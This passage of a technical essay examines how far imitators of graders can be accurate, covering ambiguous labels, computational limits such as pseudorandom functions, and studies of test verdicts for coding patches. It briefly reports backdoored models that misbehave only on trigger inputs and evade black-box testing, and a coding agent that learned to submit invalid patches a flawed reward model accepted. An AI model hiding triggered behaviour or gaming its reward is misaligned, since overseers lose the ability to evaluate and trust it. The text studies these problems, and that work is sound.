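Anahtarci calls such labels *target-blind*, meaning that their probabilities, given the item, are the same under every candidate reading. Suppose two readings disagree on a share D of items. Any prediction on one of those items is wrong under at least one reading, so a classifier's error rates under the two readings add up to at least D. The training labels are equally likely under both readings, so they can't help the learner tell which is right. The learner's expected error is therefore at least D/2 under at least one reading, whatever the sample size. Choosing a reading by coin flip gives an expected error of exactly D/2 under both.

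D/2 differs from the error floor in the coding stream in two ways. First, it is a worst case over readings, so a learner that happens to adopt the intended reading can have no error. Second, the error is measured against what the developer meant, so a learner could imitate the labelling model perfectly on every label it is likely to see and still fail at the developer's task.

The error floor remains with unlimited data only if the labels have exactly the same probabilities under both readings. If the probabilities differ even slightly, enough labels will distinguish the two readings, just as a signal that is wrong 49% of the time eventually identifies the correct lever.

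Anahtarci also proposes a way to estimate the floor without knowing the intended reading. The method treats an item as ambiguous if the labelling model gives at least two labels a probability above a threshold. It then subtracts a margin for sampling error from the share of ambiguous items and halves the result. The main experiment used Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, with 100 items and a threshold of 20%. With one wording of the moderation instruction, 29% of items were ambiguous. Subtracting a margin of 12.2 percentage points and halving the result gives a floor of 8.4%, at 90% confidence.

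Two control tasks with exact rules gave a floor of zero, as they should. A paraphrase of the original instruction also gave zero, because the model put nearly all its probability on one label. This is a reason for caution, since the measured ambiguity disappeared even though the paraphrase didn't specify whether sarcasm counts.

The experiment also doesn't show that the 8.4% reflects a disagreement between sensible readings. A model might be unsure about different items for unrelated reasons, in which case no single interpretation would explain its uncertainty. Anahtarci wrote out two possible readings and tested whether their labels stayed among those the model considered plausible. The test could guarantee only that violations affected less than about 49% of items, which is too weak to apply the floor to those readings. The method also assumes that the labels were target-blind, which the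 experiment didn't test.

More labels from the same source can't lower such a floor. The developer has to clarify the instruction, change the model or prompt, or obtain some labels that depend on the intended reading. If there are only two candidate readings, one sarcastic comment labelled by the developer is enough to tell them apart.

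## Is the imitator short of information or of computation?

An imitator can keep getting verdicts wrong because it lacks information or because it lacks computation. It lacks information if the item and the past verdicts don't determine the next verdict. Even if they do, working it out may take more computation than the imitator has. Both kinds of error persist through further training, but only errors from missing information are irreducible.

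Suppose a grader picks two large secret primes for each item and publishes only their product. Each submission claims that the middle digit of the smaller prime is even, and the grader passes it if the claim is true. The error floor is zero even though the secret is new each time, because the product has only one prime factorisation and so determines the verdict. A real imitator would probably still get about half of the verdicts wrong. The only known approach is to factor the product, and no published method can do that on an ordinary computer when the primes are large enough. The grader doesn't need to factor the product because it chose the primes.

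### A short secret that no feasible learner can find

In the factoring example, each verdict takes a long calculation. But a grader's rule can be quick to apply and still be infeasible to learn from its verdicts. Cryptographers deliberately build such rules, called *pseudorandom functions*. A pseudorandom function F_s(x) takes a secret key s and an input x. Bogdanov and Rosen's *Pseudorandom Functions* defines it by two properties. Anyone with the key can compute F_s(x) quickly. Without the key, no efficient procedure can distinguish F_s from a function whose outputs were chosen uniformly at random, even if the procedure can choose each input after seeing the previous outputs.

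Suppose a grader holds a fixed 128-bit key s and passes an item x when F_s(x) = 1. An imitator that has seen no verdicts will be wrong half the time. About 9,200 verdicts are enough in principle for a 1% error rate with 95% confidence, by the sample bound for a finite set of candidate keys, (128 ln 2 + 3.00)/0.01.

Even that number is far too high for an imitator with unlimited computing power. Two different keys should agree on about half the items, so each verdict eliminates about half the remaining wrong keys. After 150 verdicts, the expected number of wrong keys that still fit is 2¹²⁸/2¹⁵⁰, or about one in four million. The imitator then almost certainly has enough information to predict every later verdict.

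Finding the key by trying every possibility would take about 11 trillion years on a machine that tested a billion billion keys per second. The definition of F_s also rules out a cleverer, efficient method. Suppose an efficient learner could study past verdicts and then predict 60% of new ones correctly. Someone could train it on some of an unknown function's outputs and check its predictions on 1,000 fresh inputs. About 600 predictions would be right if the function was F_s. If the outputs were coin flips, only about 500 would be right, give or take 16, because old flips carry no information about new ones. The learner would therefore distinguish F_s from coin flips, which no efficient procedure can do.

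The same argument applies to any measurable advantage over guessing, so an efficient learner's error rate stays at about 50% however many verdicts it processes. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) credits this observation to Valiant (1984). The idea goes back at least to Alan Turing, whom Bogdanov and Rosen quote. Turing set up a small program on a Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to numbers they hadn't tried.

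All of this assumes that the function is secure. Bogdanov and Rosen explain that pseudorandom functions exist exactly when one-way functions do. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Proving that either kind exists would also prove that P and NP differ, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved efficiently. Particular functions can also turn out to be weaker than people thought. In December 2026, US officials announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

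Suppose a keyed function of this kind settled the open choices in the coding stream, requiring the conventional behaviour on 60% of tasks. Every feasible imitator would get at least 12% of the verdicts wrong, the same as when people write each hidden test independently. With unlimited computation and enough past verdicts, an imitator could eliminate the error under the keyed function but not under independent tests. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the grader reaches its verdicts. No efficient analysis of the verdicts could do it, because that would again distinguish the function from coin flips.

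Few graders would behave like this by accident. A key that is wrong in one bit does no better than a random key. A small change to an ordinary rubric, however, usually changes few verdicts, so an imitator that has most of the rubric right gets most verdicts right and can improve gradually.

### When more verdicts can replace computation

No number of verdicts makes a pseudorandom function learnable, but for some other secrets, extra verdicts can make up for limited computing power. Blanc and colleagues construct an example in which the grader's secret is a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables. Each item names a puzzle and a position. If the item names the secret puzzle, the verdict is the digit at that position in an error-correcting encoding of the puzzle's solution. Otherwise the verdict is a fail.

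A single pass reveals which puzzle the grader uses. An imitator with unlimited computing power can then solve it and predict every verdict. Instead of solving the puzzle, a limited imitator can collect a number of verdicts proportional to n and read the solution from them. Blanc and colleagues prove that, if such puzzles take exponential time to solve, any learner with fewer than some fixed fraction of n verdicts also needs exponential time. *Computational Sample Complexity* (Decatur, Goldreich and Ron, 1999) had studied the same kind of trade-off, using an example that relied on cryptographic assumptions. An error that shrinks as verdicts accumulate may therefore come from too little computing power rather than too little information.

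Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a statistical and a computational limit on how well a tester who sees only a model's outputs can estimate the harm it will do in use. In the statistical limit, the tester doesn't know whether the model is safe or is an unsafe one that misbehaves only on certain trigger inputs. Triggers make up a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of inputs in real use. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate harm from m random tests, its expected error on at least one of the two models is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, where L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs. If ε is 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of including a trigger. In the computational limit, an input is a pair (x, π), and it is a trigger when f(π) = x for a one-way function f. Someone with a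 secret shortcut for reversing f can turn any x into a trigger, while an efficient tester has almost no chance of finding one. But Srivastava points out that the proof fails if the tester can compute f, because the tester could then choose any π and calculate the matching x. The limit therefore isn't purely computational, since it depends on the tester not knowing which function the model uses as well as lacking the computing power to reverse it.

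### What a limited observer can use

Shannon's measures of information ignore the cost of computation. For the factoring grader, they give the product as much information about the verdict as the primes themselves. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that depends on the observer. Let V be the set of predictors that the observer can use, such as all linear models or all neural networks of a certain size. The uncertainty that remains after seeing x is the lowest average log loss of any predictor in V:

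H_V(G|X) = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(G|X) ]

Here f(G|X) is the probability that f gives to the actual verdict. The *predictive V-information* is the reduction in uncertainty from seeing x:

I_V(X→G) = H_V(G) − H_V(G|X)

where H_V(G) is the lowest loss without seeing x. If V contains every possible predictor, these are Shannon's conditional entropy and mutual information. For a smaller V, H_V(G|X) equals the log-loss floor plus the approximation error, the part of a real imitator's error that comes from the limits of its model class.

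V-information can increase through computation. Suppose a patch sets two switches, a and b, to 0 or 1 at random, and the grader passes it if exactly one of them is 1. The observer can use only models that multiply each input by a weight, add the results and convert the total into a probability. Setting a to 1 makes a pass certain when b is 0 and impossible when b is 1. These effects cancel, as do those of b, so the best such model predicts a 50% chance of passing for every patch, and the switches give this observer zero V-information about the grade.

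If the model is also given a third input c, computed from a and b to be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, a large weight on c predicts every verdict almost perfectly, so the V-information rises to one bit. The Shannon information was already one bit, because a and b determine the verdict. Xu and colleagues give decryption as a larger example. An encrypted message and its plain text are equally informative about the message's topic to a reader with unlimited computation, but the plain text is far more useful to any ordinary reader.

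The earlier proof therefore still holds, and no amount of reasoning about a patch can lower the error floor. But written reasoning can bring a language model's error closer to that floor, as c does for the linear model.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate what a limited observer can learn from what looks random to it. They consider every program P that models the data within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

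|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(data) ]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average log loss on the whole dataset. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that the observer can extract. The remaining loss is its *time-bounded entropy*, the part that the observer can't predict.

A secure generator can stretch a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. The output has at most 128 bits of Shannon entropy, because the seed determines all of it. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to efficient programs, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. To such an observer, the output looks almost entirely random and contains almost nothing to learn. A grader can therefore use computation to make a short secret look like a new coin flip for every item.

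They also trained language models to predict cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells, each on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The models received a random starting row and had to predict the row after 48 steps. The starting row and the rule determine the result exactly, so the error floor was zero in every case. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns. They improved slowly but steadily on rule 54, which mixes order with apparent randomness. They made no progress on rule 30, whose patterns look chaotic.

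The learning curve for rule 30 was flat even though the task is not irreducibly random. Simulating the rule directly takes 3,072 cell updates, and trying all 256 possible rules on one example takes fewer than 800,000, which an ordinary computer can do almost instantly. The barrier came from this type of model and training, so a plateau is weak evidence of missing information.

### Graders that hold the correct answer

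An answer key may give a grader information that the imitator can't obtain, or it may only save the grader the work of solving the problem. If a maths problem is well posed, the question determines the answer. An imitator that sees the question and the response therefore has an error floor of zero, however hard the problem is.

The floor is higher when the key contains the outcome of a future event. If the best possible forecast gives each of 100 candidates a 70% chance of winning their election, an imitator that predicts a win for each will be wrong about 30 times on average. An unpublished measurement, such as the weight of a particular stone on somebody's desk, may also be impossible to work out from the question. In many cases, more computation can remove only part of the error. A physics simulation might predict a new alloy's melting point fairly well, but it can't predict the random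 error of the instrument that measured it.

A factual question is more like a fixed secret. An imitator can't calculate who designed a particular bridge, but the answer doesn't change, so an imitator that learned it in training can reuse it.

Even in mathematics, the irreducible error is zero only if the reference answers are correct or their mistakes are predictable. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) defines a language-model judge's verdict as a function of the question, the reference answer and the candidate's answer, and describes an ideal judge as one that follows the reference. If 3% of reference answers contain unpredictable mistakes, an imitator that solves every problem correctly will still mispredict the verdict on about 3% of correct submissions.

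Incomplete reference answers cause similar errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges relying only on a reference give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits. Averaging several judges' scores doesn't help, because the judges all make the same mistake. Judges without a reference tend to accept too many wrong answers.

The imitator can try to work out the answer without the key. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), a judge first answers the question and then uses its answer as the reference. Its accuracy then depends mainly on whether it can answer correctly. When it is confident in a wrong answer, it may reject correct responses. Better reasoning can fix this for maths problems, but it can't supply a fact the judge never sees, such as the weight of the stone.

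Zhou and colleagues tested cases of both types by giving graders reference solutions and marking guidelines. Their hardest test used a benchmark of 148 olympiad-level maths problems. Five language models compared pairs of responses with and without the human-written solutions, and human experts judged 136 pairs as a standard. The solutions raised every grader's correlation with the experts by 0.18 to 0.37. The correlation for the best grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose from about 0.34 to 0.71.

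A simple program that checked only the final answers reached 0.60, better than any of the five models did when they weren't shown the solutions. Each problem determines its answer, so for judging correctness, the solutions mainly saved the graders the work of finding the answer. The experts' preferences may also have reflected how much credit they gave partial or well-explained solutions, which the problem alone doesn't determine.

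The guidelines for RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons between responses, supplied a different kind of information. For the chat and safety categories, Zhou and colleagues had a Gemini model write guidelines from 20 rated responses in each subset. These described what the raters tended to prefer, which a grader can't always work out from the question. With guidelines, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 88.0%, almost as much as the 6.3-point gain for the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Vibe-Eval, a set of questions about images, a model wrote some of the guidelines from human ratings of the same prompts. If Zhou and colleagues also used those ratings to score the graders, the guidelines revealed part of the verdict.

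The extra material helped most on difficult items. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 9.1 percentage points on RewardBench's hard chat questions and 4.3 on the ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that hard questions require more reasoning, some of which the guidelines make unnecessary. If so, the guidelines would save computation, but hard questions may also depend more on the raters' tastes.

### Does showing the hidden information settle the question?

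We can test what an imitator lacks by showing it z and measuring how much it improves, although a large improvement doesn't show that information was missing. Some benchmarks already allow this comparison. *VerifyBench* (2025), which tests graders that use reference answers, also includes a version in which the judge sees only the maths problem and the proposed solution.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define the quantity that this test estimates. Applied to a grader, it is the conditional V-information:

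I_V(Z→G|X) = H_V(G|X) − H_V(G|X,Z)

Each term on the right is an error floor plus an approximation error. Write A(X) for the approximation error without z and A(X,Z) for the approximation error with it. The difference between the two floors is the conditional mutual information, so

improvement = I(G;Z|X) + [A(X) − A(X,Z)]

The first term is the missing information. The bracketed term is the change in how far the model falls short of the best possible predictor, and it includes any computation that z saves. Suppose showing z to the model lowers its log loss by 0.4 bits per verdict. The imitator may have lacked exactly 0.4 bits of information. It may have lacked none, if z only supplied the result of a computation that the model couldn't do. Or it may have lacked 0.6 bits, of which the model could use only 0.4 even after seeing z.

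The test can therefore mislead in either direction:

| What the imitator is shown | Was information missing? | Likely improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The solution to a maths problem it can't solve | No | Large |
| The solution to a maths problem it finds easy | No | Small |
| The value "0-0-0" that the Django test demands | Yes | Large |
| The key to a pseudorandom function it can't compute | Yes, if it has seen no past verdicts | None |

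In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues selected competition maths problems that two Gemini models each solved less than 10% of the time. They then gave models up to three hints from the worked solutions, without revealing the final answers, and accuracy rose from nearly zero to over 80%. The problems already contained all the information needed to determine their answers, so the hints must have helped by reducing the work or supplying mathematical knowledge that the models lacked.

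In practice, the comparison also picks up differences in wording and format. Hossain and colleagues found that the content of the reference solution accounted for less than a third of the gap between their student's and teacher's probabilities. Hewitt and colleagues control for this by training a separate predictor for each condition and replacing the extra input with zeros in the condition without it. For a model that receives z in its prompt, a similar control is to replace z with an empty reference section or the solution to an unrelated problem.

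A stronger test adds a substitute for z computed from x alone. For example, a more capable model could solve each maths problem without seeing the key, and the imitator could receive that solution instead of the official one. The substitute contains no Shannon information beyond x, so any benefit from it must come from saved computation or from knowledge the more capable model already had. If it helps as much as the real key, there is little reason to think the imitator was missing anything in the key that x doesn't determine. If the real key helps more, the imitator may have been missing information, or the substitute may be a worse solution.

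Another test is to give the imitator more computation while keeping x the same. If a larger model or longer reasoning closes the gap between performance with and without z, then z was recoverable from x. The reference solution helped the larger of Hossain and colleagues' two models less, which suggests that z was recoverable there, but two model sizes are too few to show where the trend ends. A gap that stays open is harder to interpret, because the imitator might still need a different method or vastly more computation, as with rule 30 or the pseudorandom function.

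An imitator's true error rate is an upper limit on the floor, since the best possible imitator does at least as well. Showing that the floor is above zero requires evidence about the grader. The most direct approach is to keep x fixed and vary z as it would vary naturally. For example, several developers could read the Django bug report and independently write tests for the repair. If some tests required "0-0-0" and others required the widget to return what the user entered, no amount of computation on the report could determine the verdict.

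## How well can a model predict test results without running the code?

If a run is deterministic and has a time limit, an imitator that could read the hidden tests, the code and a complete description of the environment would have an error floor of zero. It could trace by hand how each instruction changes the computer's memory until the tests finished or the time ran out. Real models make many mistakes when they predict test results, but under these conditions every mistake is reducible.

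### Undecidability and time limits

Computability theory limits what any general method can predict about programs. Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. In 1953 H. G. Rice extended this to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) points out that no general method can therefore decide whether two programs behave identically on all valid inputs.

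Predicting the results of a test suite is a much narrower problem, because the suite runs the program on a short list of inputs for a limited time. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) kept the official limit of one hour when they reran patches from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*. A processor that performs a billion steps a second performs 3.6 trillion in an hour, so simulating that many steps always determines the result. A language model could not write out nearly that many, but the obstacle is the amount of computation, not undecidability. Ugare and Chandra narrow their problem in the same way, counting two patches as equivalent if the repository's tests give the same results for both.

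### What timing, networks and flaky tests add

The error floor is zero only if the imitator sees everything that affects the run, including library versions, random seeds, machine speed and the replies of any servers the tests contact. People rarely record all of this, and whatever they leave out is part of z.

An execution record, the log of a run, can be recovered from x if the run was deterministic and x contains the code, tests and environment. It is hidden information if it reflects something that x omits, such as a server's reply.

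*Timing* matters when a test must finish within a time limit, or when its result depends on which of two parallel processes finishes first. Language models are poor at estimating running times. Bogomolov and Zharov (2026), in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, gave twelve models the code and a test and asked how long the test would take. The best model's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by a factor of about 22. These errors change the predicted result only when the test's running time is close to its limit.

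*Networks* can change a verdict even when the code and the tests stay the same. Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 gradings from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly modifies itself. In 23 cases, all six reruns disagreed with the archived verdict:

- nine were on two tasks whose tests fetch a web address, which the sealed test environment couldn't reach;
- seven followed a revision to the list of required tests;
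- seven were on a single Django task, for reasons that Ding and colleagues couldn't identify, and these disagreements disappeared on a second machine.

Rebuilt versions of the software environments changed 16 verdicts, or 0.83%.

*Flaky tests* had less effect. Only two of the 1,929 gradings gave mixed results over three identical runs. Even if both passed only half the time, they would add just 0.05 percentage points to the share of wrong verdicts. However, three runs would miss most rare failures. *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026) found flaky behaviour in 7 of 2,162 software versions. One unchanged version failed 5 of its 30 runs. If that is its true failure rate, the best possible imitator would always predict a pass for it and be wrong 17% of the time. Both studies suggest that flakiness is usually much rarer than the 5% in the earlier example.

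A grader's environment can also cause good patches to fail consistently. To run tests offline, a grader needs a stored copy of every package that the code uses. Ding and colleagues built a store containing only the packages that the official fix needs, and tried it on tasks chosen because the fix changes those packages. With this store, the grader rejected 6 of 15 patches that had passed officially, and all six passed once the store included the packages they needed. On one task, patches from three models failed because each used a version of a small library that the store lacked. An imitator that reads the code and tests but not the store's contents can't reliably predict such failures.

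### Tracing code by reading it

Language models struggle to predict what short programs do without special training. The standard CRUXEval benchmark asks for the output of Python functions 3 to 13 lines long. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes an experiment with a small version of Meta's Code World Model. Adding step-by-step records of running Python programs to its training raised its CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%. The code and its input determine the output, so all of this gain came from reducible error. The added records didn't make the model better at repairing software, and its score on SWE-bench Verified went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

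*CodeAlchemy* (2026) tested models on longer traces in 14 programming languages. It excluded programs whose output depends on chance or on anything outside the code. It also excluded programs that compute cryptographic hashes or use seeded random-number generators, which are predictable in principle but require too much calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, still reproduced only 5.6% of the traces exactly. The benchmark kept the hardest programs and counted an answer as wrong if one character was wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model can predict whether a test passes or fails.

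Bogomolov and Zharov's experiment is closer to grading. They took 435 cases from SWE-bench Verified and showed each model the test and all the library code that the test executes. GPT-5.5 caught 73.5% of the failing tests, and 98.7% of its predicted failures were real. The other eleven models caught fewer than half. Most models strongly favoured predicting a pass, which Bogomolov and Zharov attribute to judging code by what its names and comments suggest instead of by what it does. These results may overstate how well models can predict without running the code, because someone had to run each test to find out which code to show.

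### When the model can read the tests

Ugare and Chandra gave Claude Opus 4.5 pairs of patches for the same bug and asked whether both would get the same test results. The model could read the tests, search the repository, and run small separate scripts to check how Python behaves, but it couldn't run the tests or the repository's code.

They chose 170 difficult pairs, including pairs that looked alike but differed in whether they fixed the bug. With an ordinary prompt, the model was right 78.2% of the time. It was right 88.8% of the time when it had to fill in a template with these steps:

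1. Define equivalence as having the same test results.
2. List what each patch changes and what the tests check.
3. For each test, trace the code under both patches and predict a pass or a fail.
4. If the results differ, name a test that shows the difference.
5. Draw a conclusion from the definition and the traces.

One pair of patches shows why the template helps. Both were meant to print the last two digits of a year. One called `format(year, "04d")`, and with an ordinary prompt the model assumed this was Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked up the definition and found that the same Django file has its own `format` function, which expects a date and crashes on a number. The template increased the number of steps per pair from 10 to 28.

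In a second experiment, Ugare and Chandra tested direct prediction of verdicts. They took 200 patches by a coding agent, half of them correct, and asked whether each was equivalent to the official fix. The official fix passes every test, so an equivalent patch passes too. Opus 4.5 was right on 93.0% of patches with the template and 87.0% without it. A program that only measured text similarity between the two patches was right on 73%, although Ugare and Chandra chose its cut-off using the same 200 patches, which slightly inflates its score.

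The remaining 7% included three kinds of error. Sometimes the model assumed what a function did without tracing it fully. Sometimes it found a real difference between the patches but wrongly predicted that the tests wouldn't detect it. Sometimes it guessed what an outside library did from its function names, because the library's code wasn't available. The first two are failures of reasoning. The third is partly due to missing information, which the model would have if the libraries were installed where it could read them.

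*SWE-World* reports lower accuracy for a reward model that also reads the tests and the official fix. Its largest version judged 77.0% of patches correctly, almost the same as the 76.8% for GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model not specially trained for the task. Unlike Ugare and Chandra's verifier, the reward model works from a prepared selection of code and can't look anything up in the repository.

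With 4,000 training examples, training the reward model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. A stronger model produced the reasoning used for training. It saw the true test results and wrote a derivation that led to them, without mentioning that it knew the answer. Reasoning about x can lower only the reducible error, so the whole 13-point gain came from that part.

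The less accurate version also failed as a reward model. About 20 steps into training a coding agent with it, the agent's attempts became much shorter because the agent had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the reward model accepted. Training with the reasoning version remained stable.

### When the tests are hidden

In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that is given the official fix and the repository but not the tests. It writes two to four questions about the patch, such as where the fix should take effect and what else might break. Separate agents search the repository for answers, and the verifier then gives a probability that the patch is correct.

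Papers usually report an *AUC* ("area under the curve") for such verifiers, which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Zeng and colleagues' verifier reached 0.81 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.72 on a benchmark in several programming languages. A coding model trained with this verifier as its reward solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4% for a model trained on real test results.

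Shum and colleagues' verifier is given only the record of the agent's work, not the tests or the official fix. That record includes the output of any commands and tests the agent ran, so it contains some evidence from execution. The verifier's AUC was 0.783 for attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 0.768 for attempts by the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max. When its input was limited to about 16,000 tokens, almost none of the records fitted, and using it to choose among 32 attempts by the larger model solved 66.8% of tasks, about the same as a single attempt. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, this rose to 74.4%.

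AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. *Expected calibration error* measures whether the scores are right as probabilities. It sorts predictions into groups with similar scores and averages the gap between score and pass rate:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |average score in group b − share of group b that passes|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. If patches with scores around 0.9 pass only 60% of the time, that group's gap is 0.3. Shum and colleagues' final verifier had an error of about 0.05 for both coding models.

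Both measures distinguish the two verifiers described earlier, which were almost equally good at selection even though one made training collapse. The verifier that caused the collapse often gave low scores to successful attempts and high scores to failed ones. Training with a poorly calibrated verifier also hurt performance outside SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, a coding model trained this way scored 15.0, compared with 31.3 for one trained on the final verifier's scores and 30.0 for one trained on real tests.

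### Checklists instead of tests

Another approach replaces the missing tests with written requirements. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores the repository before seeing any patch and writes a rubric, a checklist of what a correct repair should do. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. A second model reads the patch, marks each item as met or not, and reports the weighted share of items met.

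On patches by Qwen3-32B, the scores had an AUC of 0.886. Using them to choose one of 16 patches per task solved 40.6% of tasks, compared with 22.6% when choosing at random and 51.4% when choosing with the hidden tests. Raghavendra and colleagues also had an agent write its own tests and run them on the patches, but this solved only 33.6%. Running code helps little if the tests don't work or differ from the grader's.

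Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, used checklists to score 7,291 patches by fifteen systems. They calculated the AUC separately for each of the 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches, and the average was 0.826. The checklists ranked every passing patch above every failing one on 27% of these tasks and did no better than chance on 9%.

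Gerek and colleagues examined individual disagreements between the judge and the tests and found several causes, but didn't estimate how common each one is. Some tests require a detail that the task never states, as in the Django date-widget task, where none of the fifteen patches passed. In another case, a patch with a badly indented line scored 0.943 although the code couldn't load. The judge's scores were also inconsistent. Four patches made the same effective change to one Django setting, but three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24. Only the first cause, the unstated detail, produces errors that no verifier could avoid with the information it had.

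Tests can be too lenient. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review cases in which a patch passed the tests but got a low checklist score. GPT-5 judged 54% of the unmet items to be useful criticism, often because the patch hadn't dealt with the root cause or had missed an unusual input. These low scores are still wrong as predictions of the test results, although a developer might prefer the checklist's assessment.

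Verifiers may become less useful as coding models improve. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that an agent using MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.5% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt. Using a language-model verifier to choose among three attempts raised this to 75.9%, while using the hidden tests to choose raised it to 82.2%. The verifier captured about 6% of the possible gain, compared with about 63% for Raghavendra and colleagues' checklist, which was used with a much weaker coding model.

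Those studies used different verifiers, but Gerek and colleagues found a similar pattern with a single method. Passing patches scored on average 0.48 higher than failing ones for the weakest of their fifteen systems, but only 0.06 higher for the strongest. A strong system's failures may depend more often on details that only the tests reveal, or they may be harder to spot. These results don't distinguish between these explanations.

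### Why these results don't give us the floor

It is tempting to subtract the results with hidden tests from those with visible tests and call the difference the cost of missing information. The studies differ in too many other ways:

| Study | What the verifier reads besides the task and patch | Patches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ugare and Chandra | Tests, official fix, repository | 200, half correct | 93% accuracy |
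| *SWE-World* | Tests, official fix, selected code | About 55% correct | 77% accuracy |
| Zeng and colleagues | Official fix, repository | 500, balanced | AUC 0.81 |
| Shum and colleagues | The agent's record of its work | 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks | AUC 0.77–0.78 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Checklist based on the repository | 16 per task, 23% correct | AUC 0.886 |
| Gerek and colleagues | Checklist based on the repository | From fifteen systems, 400 tasks | AUC 0.826 within tasks |

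(The 55% for *SWE-World* follows from its reported accuracy, precision and recall.)

Zeng and colleagues' verifier sees the official fix but has a lower AUC than the highest-scoring verifier, which doesn't see it. Estimating the value of seeing the fix from the difference between their scores would therefore give a negative number, but extra information can't make the best possible imitator worse.

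The choice of patches has a large effect on a verifier's measured AUC. Shum and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 for the older SWE-Gym verifier on SWE-bench Verified, using patches from the two Qwen3-Coder models. Zeng and colleagues also tested this verifier on the same benchmark, but with different patches, and measured 0.61.

This can happen even to a perfect imitator. In the coding stream, under the assumptions used earlier for calibration, the best imitator has an AUC of 0.96 overall and 0.60 on the open patches alone. If a researcher removed the easy patches to make the benchmark harder, measured performance would drop sharply even though neither the imitator nor the grader had changed.

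Base rates make accuracy scores misleading. Only 22.6% of the Qwen3-32B patches in Raghavendra and colleagues' study were correct, so a program that rejected every patch would be 77.4% accurate on them, slightly more than *SWE-World*'s reward model achieved on its own patches.

The measures also differ. Converting an AUC into an error rate requires further assumptions. A verifier can raise an AUC calculated over all tasks together by recognising easy tasks, whose patches usually pass, but this doesn't raise Gerek and colleagues' within-task average. The studies also used different models, with different amounts of reasoning.

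### A comparison that could estimate the floor

Ugare and Chandra come closest to a fair comparison. On the same 200 patches, Opus 4.5 reached 86.0% in a single answer based on the problem statement and patches, and 93.0% when it could also explore the repository and had to use the template. But the second condition added reasoning, tools and information together, so the 7-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

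A controlled experiment would change only the model's access to the tests:

1. Collect several patches for each of many tasks. The tasks should be newer than the model's training data, because a model that remembers the tests isn't really working without them.
2. Run the hidden tests on each patch several times in one fixed environment, to measure flakiness.
3. Give the model the task, the repository and the patch, and ask for the probability that the patch passes. Include tests from an unrelated task, so that the prompt has the same format and length as in the next step.
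4. Ask again with the real hidden tests in place of the unrelated ones.
5. Compare the squared error or log loss on the same patches, and repeat with stronger models and longer reasoning.

Grading code has an advantage over most other kinds of grading because the error floor is known. When the model can see the tests and environment, the floor is zero apart from flakiness, so any further error in step 4 must come from the model's own limits. Suppose that, as models improve, squared error with the tests falls almost to zero while squared error without them levels off at 0.07. The model can then trace code almost perfectly, and most of the 0.07 probably comes from not knowing what the tests check.

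Even then, 0.07 would only be an upper limit on the irreducible error. Predicting which tests a project's developers are likely to write is a different skill from tracing code, and a model that knew the developers' habits better might still reduce the error.

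## How often do hidden tests require things the task never states?

About a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and a third of those in SWE-bench Pro, have a hidden test that would reject some reasonable fix. These estimates come from Aggarwal and Hu, who had two language models compare each task's description with its tests. Such a test can cause irreducible error for an imitator that can't see it, but only if the imitator can't work out what the test requires some other way.

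### Scoring the gap between task and tests

Aggarwal and Hu's measure, the *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, starts from a thought experiment. Several competent developers who work in the repository read the task description, but not the tests or the original fix. Each then writes a correct repair. A judge has to decide whether all of those repairs would pass, and gives a score from 1 to 4:

| Score | What the tests check | Would every reasonable fix pass? |
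|---|---|---|
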